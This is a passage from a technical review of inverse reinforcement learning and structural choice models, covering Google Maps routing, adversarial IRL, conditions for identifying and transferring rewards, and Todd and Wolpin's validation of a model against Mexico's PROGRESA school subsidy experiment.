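Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea to roads around the world. Rawat and Rust describe this as the largest published real-world application of IRL. The road network had about 200 million states, and the training data contained 110 million trips by people using the app for navigation. The reward combined a small neural network, whose inputs included travel time and road surface, with a separate adjustment for every road link, for a total of 360 million parameters.

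Running a full backward pass for every trip would have been very slow. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, takes a shortcut:

1. Find the best route to the destination from every road segment, using a standard route-finding method such as Dijkstra's algorithm.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, apply the soft Bellman equation H times.
3. Predict that a driver makes softmax choices for the next H segments and then follows the best route.
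4. Compare the predicted and observed features, and update the reward.

With H = 0 this is essentially maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is the Boltzmann-rational model, and with unlimited H it is maximum entropy IRL. The most accurate setting was H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many routes for the next stretch of road but simplify the rest of the trip. They also trained a separate reward for each region in parallel and merged road segments where drivers had no choice to make. Training the worldwide model still took 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over many machines.

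The paper reports a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", meaning the relative increase in the share of trips for which the model's best route exactly matched the driver's. The baseline was the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| | Fastest route with penalties | IRL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars worldwide, exact match | 42.8% | 49.6% | 16% |
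| Cars worldwide, average overlap | 69.1% | 72.1% | 4% |
| Two-wheelers in nine cities, exact match | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24% |
| Two-wheelers in nine cities, average overlap | 71.5% | 75.9% | 6% |

The gain is much smaller when measured by overlap, which gives credit for partly correct routes. Neither measure shows whether drivers arrived sooner or were happier with their routes. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters in the test cities only, because two-wheeler data weren't available worldwide.

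Most of the improvement came from the richer reward, not the new algorithm. For cars in the nine cities, the new algorithm matched 45.5% of routes when the reward was a simple weighted sum of features and 50.3% with the richer reward. Maximum entropy IRL with the richer reward matched 50.1%. The new algorithm's main benefit was reducing the computation needed for training.

Learning a reward also makes the system practical to run. Google can compute and store each road's reward once, then use ordinary route-finding software for any pair of addresses. A learned policy would have to be evaluated at every step of every requested route.

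### Trips without discounting

Abbeel and Ng discount their feature counts, but both road studies set the discount factor γ to 1. With a lower γ, drivers would prefer routes that left the slow roads until last. Even without discounting, the rewards for a trip add up to a finite total, because they stop when the driver arrives.

Without discounting, however, Z can be infinite if the cost assigned to driving is too low. Suppose two loops lead back to the same junction, and each has cost c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops, each with weight exp(−nc), so the sum over all n is finite only if c exceeds log 2 (about 0.69). The taxi study avoided most such loops by training on a smaller set of reasonably good routes. Barnes and colleagues found that maximum entropy IRL became unstable when rewards were close to zero, and proved that their own algorithm avoids this problem for any finite H. Costs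 after the tenth segment still count in full, so their horizon of ten segments isn't a form of discounting.

### What correct predictions leave open

These studies are good evidence that IRL can predict routes to destinations it hasn't been trained on, as long as the roads stay the same. They are much weaker evidence about what drivers want. Some people using Google Maps probably took a route because the app suggested it. The learned reward also compensates for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model cancelled this mistake by learning a large positive adjustment for that road, which doesn't mean that drivers prefer roads with gates. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards won't reflect people's true preferences.

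Recent work has focused on more flexible models and on individual drivers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL and imitation learning for travel, cites a 2023 method by Zhao and Liang whose rewards depend on context and a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues for planning the routes drivers prefer. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most learning-based methods still don't try to interpret their results as the costs a driver perceives.

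Even perfect predictions for every pair of addresses wouldn't determine those costs. In the three-route example, a mile costs 0.47 in any direction. If a mile driven north cost 0.27 and a mile south cost 0.67 instead, the predicted shares would stay the same for every start and destination. Northward miles minus southward miles is the same for all routes between the same two places, so the cost of each route would change by the same amount. This is potential shaping with γ = 1, where a place's potential rises by 0.2 for each mile north.

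The taxi model couldn't have learned this reward, because none of its 22 features recorded direction. The researchers chose those features rather than learning them from the drivers. Google's separate adjustments for each link could represent this reward, and only a penalty on large adjustments discourages it. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* also predicted drivers' destinations from the first part of their routes, but that wouldn't separate the two rewards either, because the model took each destination's popularity from past trips.

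The difference would matter if we used the reward to predict where someone will choose to go. Suppose a driver needs petrol and there are two identical stations, one two miles north and the other two miles south, both on straight roads. The original reward predicts that she is equally likely to choose either, while the altered one predicts that she goes north 69% of the time.

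## Using a learned reward when the dynamics change

Damage to a robot is a harder test than a new destination on the same roads, because the same motor commands now have different effects. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used a program that learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, running forwards. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained it again using only the learned reward. Copying the old way of running no longer moves the robot forwards, but the learned reward should still work if it rewards forward movement.

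### Adversarial IRL

The methods in earlier sections solve the soft Bellman equation for each guess at the reward. This is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle and whose dynamics the program doesn't know. Adversarial IRL instead trains a policy π alongside a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert and not from the policy:

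D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)]

Here f is a neural network, and training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its moves.
2. Adjust f to bring D closer to 1 for the expert's moves and closer to 0 for the policy's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

The reward in step 3 equals f − log π. The average of −log π over the policy's choices is the entropy bonus, so the remaining term, f, serves as the reward.

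Suppose an operator controls a cart on the left or right of a track. Button A moves it to the right and button B moves it to the left, wherever it is now. The operator receives a reward of 1 for each step the cart spends on the right. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the operator presses A 71% of the time. If the program's current policy presses each button half the time, the best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.71/(0.71 + 0.50) = 0.59 that a press of A came from the operator. The policy's reward is then 0.35 for A and −0.55 for B, so the program learns to press A more often.

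Once the policy matches the operator's behaviour, D is 1/2 for every move, so f = log π, the reward that fits any behaviour. This reward is −0.34 for pressing A and −1.24 for pressing B, wherever the cart is.

### Swapping the buttons

Now someone rewires the cart so that A moves it to the left and B to the right.

| Reward | Presses A, old wiring | Presses A, new wiring | Time on the right, new wiring |
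|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| f = log π | 71% | 71% | 29% |

The reward log π fits the operator's behaviour perfectly under the old wiring, but it favours the wrong button under the new one. It is a shaped version of the true reward, f = r + γV(next state) − V(current state), where V is the value function under the old wiring. Being on the right was worth 1 more than being on the left, and f includes a bonus for pressing button A because A used to lead to the right.

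Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h, each with its own neural network:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

After training, h is discarded and g is used as the reward in the new environment. In the cart example, g is 1 on the right and 0 on the left, and h equals V, apart from constants that don't affect behaviour. V is 13.41 on the right and 12.41 on the left, so pressing A on the left gives f = 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.34, as before. But with g alone as the reward, the operator presses B 71% of the time under the new wiring, which is correct.

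Separating the reward g from the shaping term h works only because g can't depend on the action. If it could, g = log π with h = 0 would fit just as well, and discarding h would remove nothing. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on the action, but ties the shaping term to a measure of the agent's influence over what happens next.

### Crawling on two legs

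Fu and colleagues also tested a maze in which the way round a wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs (higher is better):

| Method | Maze with the wall moved | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
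| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The copied policy came from generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method whose discriminator ends up outputting 1/2 everywhere, so it provides no reward to reuse. That policy had run almost perfectly on four legs. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn to face the way it was going and crawl on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

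At the time, Fu and colleagues knew of only one other IRL method that could handle tasks of this size with unknown dynamics. The state-only restriction can lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. On a running task with the half-cheetah, a two-legged robot, the unrestricted version scored 1,840, slightly above the expert's 1,811, while the state-only version scored 892.

### When a state-only reward is still wrong

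The proof that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, which rules out cases like Zurcher's, where replacing an engine costs money whatever its mileage. The dynamics must be deterministic. Finally, a chain of links must connect every state to every other, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

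Without the links, even a state-only reward can still contain some shaping. Suppose an agent always alternates between day and night, and γ is 0.9. A bonus of 9 each day cancels the discounted penalty of 10 the following night, whatever the agent does. If the dynamics changed so that the agent could choose to stay in the daytime, the bonus would distort its choices.

Fu and colleagues also state a more general theorem, that if the true reward depends only on the state and the states are linked, any state-only reward that fits the expert's behaviour is correct up to a constant. They don't restrict this theorem to deterministic dynamics, but it can fail when the dynamics are random. Suppose the cart's buttons are disconnected and the cart ends up on the left 75% of the time, whatever the operator presses. The two positions are linked, but the operator has no reason to prefer either button.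 A reward of −1 for being on the right explains this behaviour as well as the true reward of +1. Once the buttons work again, the operator would press A 71% of the time under the true reward and 29% under the reversed one.

Cao and colleagues give a condition that also applies when transitions are random. Subtracting one action's transition table from the tables of the other actions must leave n − 1 linearly independent rows, where n is the number of states. For deterministic dynamics, this is equivalent to requiring that all the states be linked. The disconnected buttons fail the condition because their tables are identical, so the subtraction leaves only zeros.

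### Watching experts in two environments

If the reward may depend on the action, behaviour in one environment is never enough to identify it, but adding a second environment can be. The operator presses A 71% of the time with the cart's old wiring and 29% with the new. If the reward were log π, the operator would press A 71% of the time with either wiring, so we can rule that reward out.

The equations are the same as for two doctors who share a reward, except that the dynamics can now differ as well as the discount factors. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' requirement into a test that a computer can easily carry out. For each action a, write two tables side by side,

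[ I − γ₁P₁ₐ , I − γ₂P₂ₐ ]

where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the transition tables for action a in the two environments. Stack these pairs for all the actions. As with the doctors, the experts' policies determine their shared reward up to a constant exactly when the stack has rank 2n − 1. The cart's two wirings pass, with a rank of 3 for two states. So did all 100 of the random problems that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 states and 5 actions.

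The test always fails if part of the state is beyond the agent's control, such as the direction of the wind. An agent that gets a bonus whenever the wind blows from the west will behave the same way as it would without the bonus, because it can't change the wind. Observing more experts therefore can't reveal the bonus. But the bonus also doesn't affect predictions of the agent's behaviour, as long as the wind stays beyond its control.

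Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for prediction. Experts in two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. This is also a comparison of ranks, so we can check it before anyone acts in the third environment. In a windy grid with 400 states, experts under four wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern. In a model of a firm's investment, where the firm can't influence shocks to its productivity, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the experts' choices still determined what the firm would do if the shocks became much larger.

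Both conditions take the discount factors as given, since γ₁ and γ₂ appear in the tables.

### Why passing the rank test isn't enough

Suppose the cart's buttons are disconnected in the first environment, as before. In the second, the cart ends up on the left 25% of the time, or 26% if the operator presses B when it is already there. The rank is now 3, so unlimited data would determine the reward. But the reward barely affects the operator's choices. With the cart on the left, an operator who likes the right presses B 49.8% of the time, and one who dislikes it presses B 50.2% of the time. An observer would need to see roughly 100,000 choices to tell the two operators apart reliably.

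*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses these dynamics to show that the rank condition is too weak in practice, where observers have only a limited number of demonstrations. Rank can't distinguish environments that differ slightly from ones that differ a lot.

They measure the difference with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. Setting constants aside, the rewards that fit the operator's behaviour in each of two cart environments form a line, and the true reward is where the two lines cross. A small error in the position of either line moves the crossing only slightly if the lines meet at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel. The angle between them is the second principal angle, θ₂. (The first is always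 zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in either environment.) For the cart, θ₂ is 84° between the two wirings, but only 0.4° between the disconnected buttons and the barely connected ones.

If the experts fall short of the best possible result under the learned reward by at most ε, then an agent that plans with that reward in any new environment loses at most

ε / [C sin²(θ₂/2)]

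under the true reward. C depends on the problem, including the discount factor and the temperature. For the same ε and C, narrowing the angle from 84° to 0.4° makes this limit more than 40,000 times larger.

A second theorem shows that a reward learned from one environment carries over to similar dynamics. The possible loss grows with the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one.

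These limits are very loose as numerical guarantees. For softmax agents, 1/C includes the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)α)), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. The angles are more useful for comparing environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards from two experts in a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and used them to plan with a south wind. Stronger winds made the two experts' environments more different, and the learned rewards transferred better.

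### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations often cost more than changing the environment. A laboratory can easily alter the weight of an object that a robot has to lift, but it needs a skilled person for each demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for choosing the environment for each demonstration from a fixed list:

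1. As a warm-up, ask the expert to demonstrate in each environment in turn, then fit a reward to the results.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to each possible change in the reward.
3. Compare this with how much the demonstrations so far have revealed about the same change.
4. Ask for the next demonstration in the environment with the most left to reveal, fit the reward again and return to step 2.

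Amin and Singh's experimenter also chose a series of mazes, but observed an optimal agent's complete policy in each one. Villin and colleagues' method, by contrast, has a guarantee for limited data from softmax experts. After the warm-up, the worst loss in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent components of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on how many environments are on the list. The corresponding guarantee for taking the environments in turn gets worse as the list grows. In environments that aren't on the list, some error may remain even with unlimited demonstrations, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

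The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the dynamics and the expert's temperature. The expert plans over a known number of steps and counts them equally, so there is no discount factor to estimate.

In a test with 100 small mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. This version had no warm-up, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The warm-up length required by the theory depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up.

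The program often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave plenty of open space, a softmax expert wanders at random, which shows that all reachable squares are equally rewarding.

They also tested rewards learned from 100 demonstrations in 1,000 environments that weren't on the list. Here the list had ten environments, some much more alike than others:

| Method | Worst loss in an unseen environment |
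|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| Copying the expert from one environment | 0.200 |
| IRL from one environment | 0.244 |

IRL from a single environment did worse than copying, so learning a reward does not guarantee better transfer. IRL did better only with demonstrations from several environments, and only slightly better unless the program chose those environments well. Active choice did not help when all the environments it could choose from gave the same information about the reward.

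### Learning the reward and the new values together

Sometimes the expert can demonstrate in only one environment, but the reward will be used in another, for which there are ordinary records. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) argue that estimating the reward and planning with it jointly is less sensitive to errors in the reward estimate than the obvious approach of doing one after the other.

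Recovering a reward from a policy and an anchor means solving an equation in which the unknown values appear on both sides. A program that fits these values to data solves the equation only approximately, and the error in the values can be much larger than the mismatch between the two sides. For example, if q = 1 + 0.9q, then q is 10. If the program stops at q = 9, the right-hand side is 9.1, so the mismatch is 0.1 although q is off by 1. The two-stage method passes this error on to the reward, and then to the values in the new environment.

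The mismatch also gives the correction, since 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 is exactly the missing amount. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments as a single *minimax* problem. One set of functions represents the values, and another is chosen to show where the equations fail worst. Hao and colleagues prove that, close to the solution, this has the same effect as adding the correction. Both methods still have two sources of error, because the program has to estimate the dynamics of both environments from limited data.

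The coupled method may not always perform better, since it has to solve a larger problem. For both methods, the guaranteed upper bound on the new policy's loss shrinks slowly, with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many records from both environments.

They compared the methods on a simulator with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The new environment had different dynamics, a different discount factor and a different temperature. With 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 ordinary ones from the new environment, the coupled method reduced the average squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7. But it barely improved the resulting policy, whose loss fell from 0.171 to 0.168. At two higher temperatures, the loss fell by 4% and 1%. The coupled method is therefore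 much better for estimating how well patients would do, but only slightly better for choosing their treatment.

Both methods assume that the two discount factors and an anchor are known. In the simulator, the anchor was the option of giving no treatment. In a real hospital, someone would have to assume how good or bad it is to leave each kind of patient untreated, and a wrong assumption could do the same damage as in engine replacement.

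## Predicting how families respond to an untried school subsidy

Most of the tests in changed environments used simulated agents, whose rewards the researchers had written themselves. Nobody knows the true rewards of real families, but a randomised experiment can show whether a forecast of their behaviour comes true. Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which included such an experiment, paid poor rural families a monthly sum for each child who attended at least 85% of school days. The payments rose from 70 pesos in the third year of primary school to 255 pesos for girls and 225 for boys in the third year of secondary school. A lottery assigned 320 villages to receive the money from autumn 1998 and 186 as controls.

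Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, estimated a model on families who had received no subsidy, used it to forecast the subsidy's effects, and compared the forecast with the experiment's results. The study later appeared in a journal as Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

### Children's wages as the price of school

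School was free, so past records couldn't show how families respond to its price. But the wages a child could earn by working instead did vary. Suppose a family gives up 6,000 pesos a year in wages by sending a child to school. A subsidy of 1,000 pesos cuts the loss to 5,000, so the family should choose school about as often as a similar family with no subsidy whose child could earn 5,000.

This argument assumes that a peso of subsidy matters as much to parents as a peso of the child's wages. Orazio Attanasio and colleagues, who also studied PROGRESA, dropped that assumption, but to do so they needed data from families already receiving the subsidy.

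It also requires something that changes wages without changing how much parents value school. Todd and Wolpin used distance to the nearest city, but in their estimates it barely affects children's wages (the effect is a quarter of its standard error), so the model must rely mostly on other assumptions, such as how wages rise with age. They also observed wages only for children who worked, about 8% of those aged 12 to 15. The model estimates the average wage offer at about a third of the average wage that working children accepted, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of offers.

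### A model of schooling and fertility

Each year, a couple in the model decides whether to have another child. For each child aged 6 to 15, they also choose between school, staying at home and, from age 12, paid work. The couple's rewards depend on the family's consumption, the number of children, how much schooling the children have and how much they help at home. Finishing primary school (grade 6) or junior secondary school (grade 9) can bring an extra reward. Families cannot save or borrow, and they plan ahead until the wife is 59. Todd and Wolpin set γ to 0.95 a year instead of estimating it.

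The estimation method is similar to Rust's and solves a forward problem for every guess at the rewards. A family can have up to eight children of different ages and school grades, which creates too many states for an exact solution. Todd and Wolpin therefore calculated values at 2,500 states and fitted a polynomial to estimate the rest. They also allowed for three types of family with different preferences and earnings. The data covered 3,311 landless families, including those in the subsidised villages before the payments began.

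Todd and Wolpin chose the form of the reward function partly by how well it fitted these data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence that the model is right. That is why they left the subsidised families' later choices out of the estimation.

### What the experiment found

The table compares the forecasts with the experiment, and gives both effects as ranges. The experimental effect is a range because there are three ways to calculate it: comparing subsidised villages with controls, comparing subsidised villages before and after the subsidy, or subtracting the gap between the two groups before the subsidy from the gap after it. The forecast effect is a range because Todd and Wolpin made forecasts for three sets of families without the subsidy.

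| Children | Actual attendance with subsidy | Forecast attendance | Experimental effect, points | Forecast effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind in school, grade 6 finished | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind in school, grade 6 finished | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

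The model's forecasts of attendance with the subsidy for all children aged 12 to 15 are within one percentage point of actual attendance, but two errors offset each other. The model underestimated attendance without the subsidy. In the control villages in 1998, it predicted that 61.8% of girls and 68.8% of boys would attend, but 66.5% and 72.5% did. It also overestimated the effect of the subsidy, predicting that it would raise attendance by 11 or 12 percentage points for both sexes.

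The experiment isn't precise either. With around 200 girls and 200 boys in each group, chance alone could shift the simple comparison between villages by 8 or 9 points in either direction. In the full PROGRESA sample, which includes families with land, the effect on boys was about as large as the effect on girls, so the low figures for landless boys may be partly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the errors in the forecasts for older children who had fallen behind, since those forecasts were too high for both sexes.

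Families in the control villages might also have kept children in school because they expected to join the programme later. Todd and Wolpin think this unlikely, because programme staff took care not to tell the families about it and the model fits their choices about equally well before and after the subsidy began elsewhere.

### Why a wrong anchor can still give the right forecast

An observer could forecast the mouse's response to a better snack without knowing its true reward, and the same is true of a family's response to a subsidy. Suppose that two sets of rewards, r and r', both fit a family's choices under the same γ and dynamics. Subtracting Cao and colleagues' formula for one from the same formula for the other gives

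r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = W(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) W(s')

where W is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping, with −W as the potential. Now add a known amount g(s,a), such as a subsidy, to both sets of rewards. The difference between them is the same as before, so it is still potential shaping, and both sets predict the same behaviour. An economist who assumes the wrong reward for the anchor action ends up with r' instead of r, but her forecast is still right. So is her estimate of how much the subsidy benefits the family, because W is the same with and without it.

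The proof fails if the policy multiplies the reward for one action, because this scales the shaping term for that action but not for the others, so the terms no longer cancel. Changing the dynamics or γ causes the same problem.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that if the dynamics and γ stay the same, only three changes to the rewards give an identified forecast whatever those dynamics are: adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding one common amount to every reward. They credit the result about known additions to earlier work. Removing an action also gives an identified forecast if the states and the dynamics of the remaining actions don't change.

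For other changes, they give a test. Write P₀ for the anchor's transition table, P_a for the table under action a, and

A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP₀)⁻¹

This matrix shows how a change in the anchor's assumed reward alters the reward that the economist infers for action a. Suppose a policy multiplies the list of rewards for action a by a matrix H_a, and the anchor's by H₀. The forecast is identified exactly when, for every action a,

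H_a A_a = Ã_a H₀

where Ã_a is the same matrix as A_a but with the new dynamics. The left side is how much the economist's assumption about the anchor shifts the new reward for action a. The right side is how much that reward would have to shift to leave her forecast unchanged. A known subsidy leaves every H equal to the identity matrix and Ã_a equal to A_a, so it passes. An economist can run the test using only γ and the dynamics, before estimating any rewards.

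In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study how far economists can narrow down forecasts that fail such a test.

### Two years of school

Suppose parents decide in each of two years whether to send a child to school. In the first year, half of the children attend. In the second year, 73% of those who attended continue, and 12% of those who left return. Let α = 1 and γ = 0.9, with staying out of school as the anchor. The true reward for staying out is 0, or 1 if the child left a year ago, because that child now has a steady job.

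In the second year, the log-odds of attending are 1 for a child who attended the first year and −2 for one who left. Not attending is worth 0 to the first child and 1 to the second, so carrying on is worth 1 and coming back is worth 1 − 2 = −1. The soft value of starting the second year is therefore log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313 for the child who attended and log(e⁻¹ + e¹) = 1.127 for the one who left. Since the first year's log-odds are 0, attending that year must be worth −0.9 × (1.313 − 1.127) = −0.17.

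An economist who doesn't know about the job assumes that staying out is always worth 0. She concludes that coming back is worth −2, that a child who left has a value of only 0.127, and that attending in the first year is worth −1.07. Her rewards fit the families' choices perfectly. A second economist knows about the job but thinks γ is 0.5, and his rewards fit perfectly too. Here is what each would forecast:

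| Policy and forecast | Correct assumptions | Job assumed worth 0 | γ assumed to be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of 1 for attending in the first year: first-year attendance | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Grant of 1 for attending in each year: first-year attendance | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| Bonus of 2 in the second year for attending both years: first-year attendance | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Halving the dislike of coming back: share of leavers who return | 18% | 27% | 18% |

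The wrong anchor doesn't distort the predictions in the first three rows because each policy adds a known amount. In the last row, half of the true dislike is 0.5, but the economist who overlooked the job thinks it is 1, so she expects the policy to help twice as much as it does.

### When the policy is a percentage

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated market to show how much such forecasts can differ. A firm pays 9 to enter, and the economist assumes that either the firm's fixed cost of staying or its scrap value (the money it recovers on leaving) is zero. The table shows how often the firm enters when market conditions are average. Without a subsidy, it enters 87.5% of the time.

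| Economist's assumption | Inferred entry cost | Enters if the cost falls by 0.9 | Enters if the cost falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 9 | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Scrap value is zero | −0.5 | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixed cost is zero | 113.5 | 90.3% | 99.8% |

Cutting the true entry cost by 0.9 is the same as cutting it by 10%. But an economist who assumes that a firm recovers nothing when it leaves will infer, from how readily the firm enters, that it is paid 0.5 to enter. Under her estimate, a 10% cut reduces that payment and so acts as a tax. She therefore predicts less entry when there will be more.

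The same thing can happen with real data. In his 2013 model of American farmland, Paul Scott used leaving land out of crops as the anchor and assumed that it has no cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced this assumption with data on land prices, which they treated as a direct measure of the value function. They rejected Scott's assumption, estimating that taking a field out of crops costs about $2,400 an acre on average. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted opposite responses to an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax. A weakness of the land-price version is its assumption that a field sells for exactly what it is worth to its owner.

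### Payments that come later

Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume that γ is known. In the school example, the forecast for a one-off grant for attending now is the same under any γ, because the grant leaves the future unchanged and the model already fits how often families choose school without it. The later bonus of 2 raises the value of having attended by 1.74, and families weight that increase by γ. The first-year log-odds of choosing school therefore rise by 0.9 × 1.74 = 1.56 if γ is 0.9 and by 0.5 × 1.74 = 0.87 if γ is 0.5.

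PROGRESA most resembles the grant in each year. In the example, a badly wrong γ changes the forecast for such a grant by only four points, which an experiment of PROGRESA's size could easily miss. The fairly good match between forecast and experiment is therefore weak evidence that Mexican families have a γ of 0.95. Abbring and Daljord cite a review that found that estimated discount factors vary a lot between populations and kinds of choice.

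Some outside evidence suggests that families do look ahead. Todd and Wolpin mention an earlier test by Michael Keane and Wolpin, who modelled young men's choice of occupation and then forecast their later careers. A myopic version of that model gave implausible forecasts. This counts against a γ of zero, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.95 and, say, 0.8.

The safe cases also require the subsidy and the rewards to be in the same units. PROGRESA paid in pesos, so Todd and Wolpin needed children's wages to estimate how much a peso matters to parents compared with everything else. If that estimate is wrong, even a forecast for a known subsidy will be wrong.

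### Other ways to spend the money

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare programmes that Mexico had not tried. For each programme, they simulated every family from marriage until the wife was 59, as if the programme had always existed. Parents in the sample earned about 12,000 pesos a year.

| Programme | Girls' years of school by 16 | Boys' years of school by 16 | Cost per family, pesos |
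|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 6.42 | 0 |
| Original subsidy | 6.83 | 6.96 | 26,096 |
| Half the subsidy | 6.56 | 6.68 | 12,318 |
| Double the subsidy | 7.30 | 7.44 | 59,956 |
| Grades 6 to 9 only | 6.67 | 6.79 | 15,691 |
| Grades 6 to 9 only, payments 43% larger | 6.97 | 7.07 | 25,193 |
| Bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9 | 6.50 | 6.58 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions | 6.41 | 6.53 | 237,000 |

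The model predicts that ending payments for the early grades would lose about 30% of the subsidy's gain in schooling, even though nearly all children finish those grades anyway. Money for a younger child makes it easier for the family to do without an older child's wages. Families with only one child would lose nothing, while those with four would lose 29% of the gain. Even so, using the money for larger payments in grades 6 to 9 would increase schooling by about 25% more than the original subsidy, at slightly lower cost.

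The forecast for the graduation bonus is the most doubtful. It predicts that the share of children finishing grade 9 would rise by about ten percentage points, but that the share finishing grade 6 would fall slightly, because families would concentrate on the children most likely to earn the bonus. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that these effects require families to look ahead. A bonus of 30,000 pesos three years away is worth about 25,700 pesos today to a family with γ = 0.95, but about 15,400 to a family with γ = 0.8. The experiment didn't test any payment with a delay like this.

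The figures in the table also depend on the model's long-range forecasts, which are less reliable than the one-year forecasts that Todd and Wolpin compared with the experiment. Without a subsidy, the model predicts average years of schooling almost exactly, but it predicts that only 20% of girls and 23% of boys finish grade 9, when about 31% of each did.

The simulations also hold children's wages fixed. If a subsidy took many children out of work, employers might have to pay the others more, which would make leaving school more tempting. Todd and Wolpin repeated the forecast for the original subsidy with wages 25% higher. Girls kept 85% of the gain in schooling and boys kept 69%. The 25% figure was a guess, because the model doesn't include employers.

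### Forecasts without an experiment

Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, survey many later studies that combine experiments with models of this kind. Researchers disagree about how best to combine them. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* argues that keeping one group's data back to test the model is intuitively appealing but not well grounded. In Mexico, the subsidised families' choices were the only direct evidence of how parents respond to being paid, so holding them back would have meant estimating the model without that evidence. Attanasio and colleagues used those choices to estimate their model, so they couldn't also use them as an independent test.

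Economists often have no experiment to test their forecasts against. The model behind the Danish car tax forecast is more complete than Todd and Wolpin's in that it includes the trade in cars and calculates a new market equilibrium for each tax. Rawat and Rust compare this kind of simulation to crash-testing a policy before anyone implements it. But Denmark has no equivalent of Mexico's subsidised families, a group whose choices could show whether the model forecasts correctly.

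## Predicting AI systems from their past choices

Before releasing an AI system, a developer can watch it in thousands of tests and repeat any of them, which no economist could do with Mexican families or Harold Zurcher. But users will put the system in situations that no test covered, and the developer needs to know how it will behave in them.

### When the observer knows the reward but not the beliefs

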